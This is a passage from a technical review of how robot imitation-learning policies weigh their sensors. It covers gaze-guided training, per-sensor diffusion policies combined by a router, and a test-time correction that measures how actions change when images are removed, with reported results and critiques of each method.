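The program computes the activation map by averaging the absolute values of the image encoder's last-layer output over all channels, applying a softmax and enlarging the result to the size of the image. The added term rewards strong activation where the person looked and weak activation elsewhere. The trained policy runs without gaze data.

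One set of games showed the previous action on the screen, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. With this misleading cue, GABRIL scored 27% higher than behavioural cloning on average, and the next-best method that adds a gaze term to the loss scored 13% higher. Without the cue, the gains were 13% and 5%. In the driving simulator, GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning by about 8% on both familiar and new routes. On two games, GABRIL achieved reasonable results with gaze data for a fifth of the recordings.

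Gaze did not remove the shortcut, however. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the cue on screen scored lower than plain behavioural cloning without it. On *DemonAttack*, for example, plain cloning scored 734 without the cue and 263 with it, while GABRIL scored 437 with it.

A theorem in the paper shows that the policy ignores misleading cues completely if the person's gaze doesn't depend on those cues and all the encoder's features can be recovered from the gaze map. The researchers say that neither condition holds in practice, because people get distracted and a policy needs more than an object's location to choose an action. Strong activation in a region is also only an indirect sign that the action depends on that region. Attention has the same weakness as a measure of reliance.

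Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test robot arms, where gaze would be harder to use. They note that gaze is difficult to record when the demonstrator moves in an open space. An operator who watches the robot directly never looks at the wrist camera's image, so a program would have to work out where the object they are looking at appears in each camera's view. Gaze also carries no direct information about touch, and GABRIL does not address policies that copy past actions. Gaze could still provide the list of focal objects that EGR needs, so no one would have to write one for every task.

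### Weights learned from the imitation loss

Instead of asking a person, a training program can learn how much each sensor should count. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Manipulation via Multi-Modal Policy Consensus*, train separate diffusion policies for each sensor. Each policy also receives the robot's own state, such as joint angles. To generate an action, a diffusion policy starts from noise and repeatedly predicts how to correct it. A small network called the router gives each sensor i a weight w_i, with all weights summing to 1, and the robot uses the weighted sum of the corrections:

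combined correction = Σ w_i · (correction from sensor i).

This approximates multiplying the policies' probability distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. A policy with a narrow distribution then has more influence than one with a wide distribution. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian and both weights are 0.5. If the vision policy's distribution is centred on a 10 cm move with a spread of 4 cm, and the touch policy's on a 4 cm move with a spread of 1 cm, the weighted product is centred at about 4.4 cm. Before contact, the touch policy's distribution might have the same centre but a spread of 8 cm, which would put the product's centre at 8.8 cm. The robot therefore relies more on touch after contact, although the weights stay the same.

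The method's description is inconsistent about whether the weights change during a task. In the formulas, they depend on the robot's current readings, but the text also describes them as "fixed at execution". The researchers report that touch gains influence when an object disappears from view. As the example shows, that could happen whether or not the weights change.

The table compares success rates in percent on two real tasks: finding and picking up a hidden marker, and turning a spoon within the gripper.

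| Task | Cameras only | Cameras and touch, joined | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marker | 35 | 5 | 65 |
| Spoon | 67 | 21 | 75 |

The joined policy did far worse than one with cameras only, whereas a policy that ignored touch should do about as well. It evidently reacted to touch in harmful ways, which fits nuisance sensitivity better than Chen and colleagues' argument that ordinary training treats touch as noise because it matters for only a small part of the task. But on the tasks in *TacVLA*, touch without a contact rule raised the average, perhaps because that policy started from a large pretrained model rather than from scratch.

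In simulation, where the sensors were colour cameras, depth measurements and features from a pretrained vision model, separate policies averaged 66% over four tasks, compared with 56% for the joined version and 54% for the colour cameras alone. Separate policies also let an engineer add a sensor by training a policy for it and combining that policy with the existing ones.

Training the policies separately can make the touch policy confident before the gripper touches anything. Until contact, its only informative input is the robot's state, which predicts the demonstrated action well if the target is always in the same place. When the distributions are multiplied, this confidence gives the arm-position shortcut a strong influence on the action.

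The router does not correct this, because the demonstrations also determine its weights. The project's website shows occasional failures under extreme sensor corruption, including one in which an arm gets stuck in a bag.

### The effect of images on the current action

The most direct way to find out whether a policy uses its cameras is to remove the images and see whether the action changes. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces IDR, a method that does this at every step while the robot works and leaves the trained policy unchanged. IDR computes the action a from all inputs, the action a₀ with all images set to zero, and a third action with the arm's state set to zero. The image effect E is the size of the difference between a and a₀.

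If E is below a threshold, IDR assumes that the policy is neglecting its cameras and outputs

a + 0.08 · (a − a₀),

plus a much smaller, limited correction based on the arm's state. If E is above the threshold, the action stays as it is. The threshold is roughly the policy's average image effect.

The measurements show that the same policy can rely on images to very different degrees with different robots and tasks, so a designer cannot assign it one fixed level of reliance. For X-VLA, a small policy designed for many kinds of robots, images accounted for 30% of the combined effect of images and arm state on LIBERO, and 93% on another set of simulated tasks with a different robot.

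IDR raised the average success of four VLAs on LIBERO by 0.5 to 1.4 points. It helped more in tests with varied backgrounds, lighting and added objects, where X-VLA improved from 73% to 79%. On a real two-armed robot, average success rose from 56.5% to 75.3%. Successful attempts took an average of 42 seconds, down from 54, although IDR runs the network three times per step.

The LIBERO gains are too small to be convincing. As a control, the researchers reversed the sign of the corrections for π0.5. Its average fell from 96.3% to 95.1%, but even with the reversed corrections it scored higher than the unmodified policy on two of the four task groups. Differences of one or two points can evidently arise without a useful correction. Applying the correction at every step gave 96.2%, which suggests any benefit depends on when IDR intervenes.

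The two-sensor example shows a problem with the correction. If A is the images and B is the arm's position, each with a weight of 0.5, removing the images reduces the command from z to 0.5z. The correction therefore adds 0.08 × 0.5z, and the hand moves 4% too far. An error d in the arm reading still shifts the command by 0.5d, because IDR increases the contribution of the images without reducing the contribution of the arm reading.

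Larger commands might explain part of the improvement. Suh and colleagues found that π0.5 made smaller movements when its scene camera image was black. If blank images have the same effect on other policies, the difference a − a₀ points partly in the direction of the movement, and adding it makes the movement larger. This would help a robot that tends to stall, as the unmodified policy did in the real tests. A simple control would be to enlarge every command by a few percent without measuring any image effect.

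A more basic problem is that E measures how much the policy reacts to its images but not whether that reaction is appropriate. When toys in front of the wrist cameras stall a moving robot, the images have a large effect on the action, so IDR leaves the faulty command unchanged. The correct command may hardly depend on the current image when the robot drives steadily down a clear path, yet IDR treats the small effect as a sign that the policy is ignoring its images. IDR also blanks all cameras at once, so E does not show which camera the policy is using. For policies that generate actions from random noise, all three predictions must also start from the same noise, as with EGR's velocity comparisons.

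The researchers also tried making the arm's state the main source of the correction for X-VLA, which relied on it most. Average success on LIBERO fell from 96% to 77%, and success on the Object tasks fell from 99% to 51%. This suggests that strengthening the input a policy already relies on most is a poor rule.

### Learned estimates and hand-written rules

The table sets out what each method uses to judge a sensor and what the judgement then controls.

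| Method | Source of the estimate | What it controls | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGR | Visible area of listed objects | Strength of two penalties | Training |
| SomaAlign | Error in rebuilding hidden values, plus hand-set weights | How sharply pairs of sensors are aligned | Training |
| TacVLA | Pressure threshold | Whether touch enters the network | Every step |
| GABRIL | Demonstrator's gaze | Where image features are active | Training |
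| Policy consensus | Imitation loss | Influence of each sensor's policy | Every step |
| IDR | Change in the action without images | Correction to the action | Every step, after training |

Suppose one camera shows only a cup that the robot has to pick up, and another shows only a bowl that always stands beside the cup. SomaAlign would score the two images alike because they are about equally easy to rebuild. The imitation loss does not push a router toward the camera with the cup. A version of IDR that blanked one camera at a time could show that the policy depends on the bowl, but not that this is a mistake. EGR's object list and the demonstrator's gaze both identify the cup, because they add information that the recorded images and actions lack.

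That information is limited by the person's foresight. If the task changes to putting the cup beside the bowl and nobody adds the bowl to the list, EGR will train the policy to ignore the camera that shows it. Gaze data adapts more easily to such changes, since the demonstrator will probably look at the bowl before putting the cup down, but it covers only what people inspect by eye. A pressure threshold is narrower still and cannot be used to choose between the two cameras.

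Mistakes in a rule are easier to correct than mistakes in learned weights. An engineer who finds that a sponge does not register as contact can lower the contact threshold. To correct a learned router that favours the bowl, the engineer needs new demonstrations in which the cup and the bowl move independently.

Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing TacVLA's threshold with a more adaptive weighting, which could respond to light contact that the present rule misses. But if the policy learns that weighting from the same 50 demonstrations per task, it could learn to increase the weight on touch at a particular arm position instead of at contact. The researchers could test for this by moving the object and checking whether the weight still rises at the old position.
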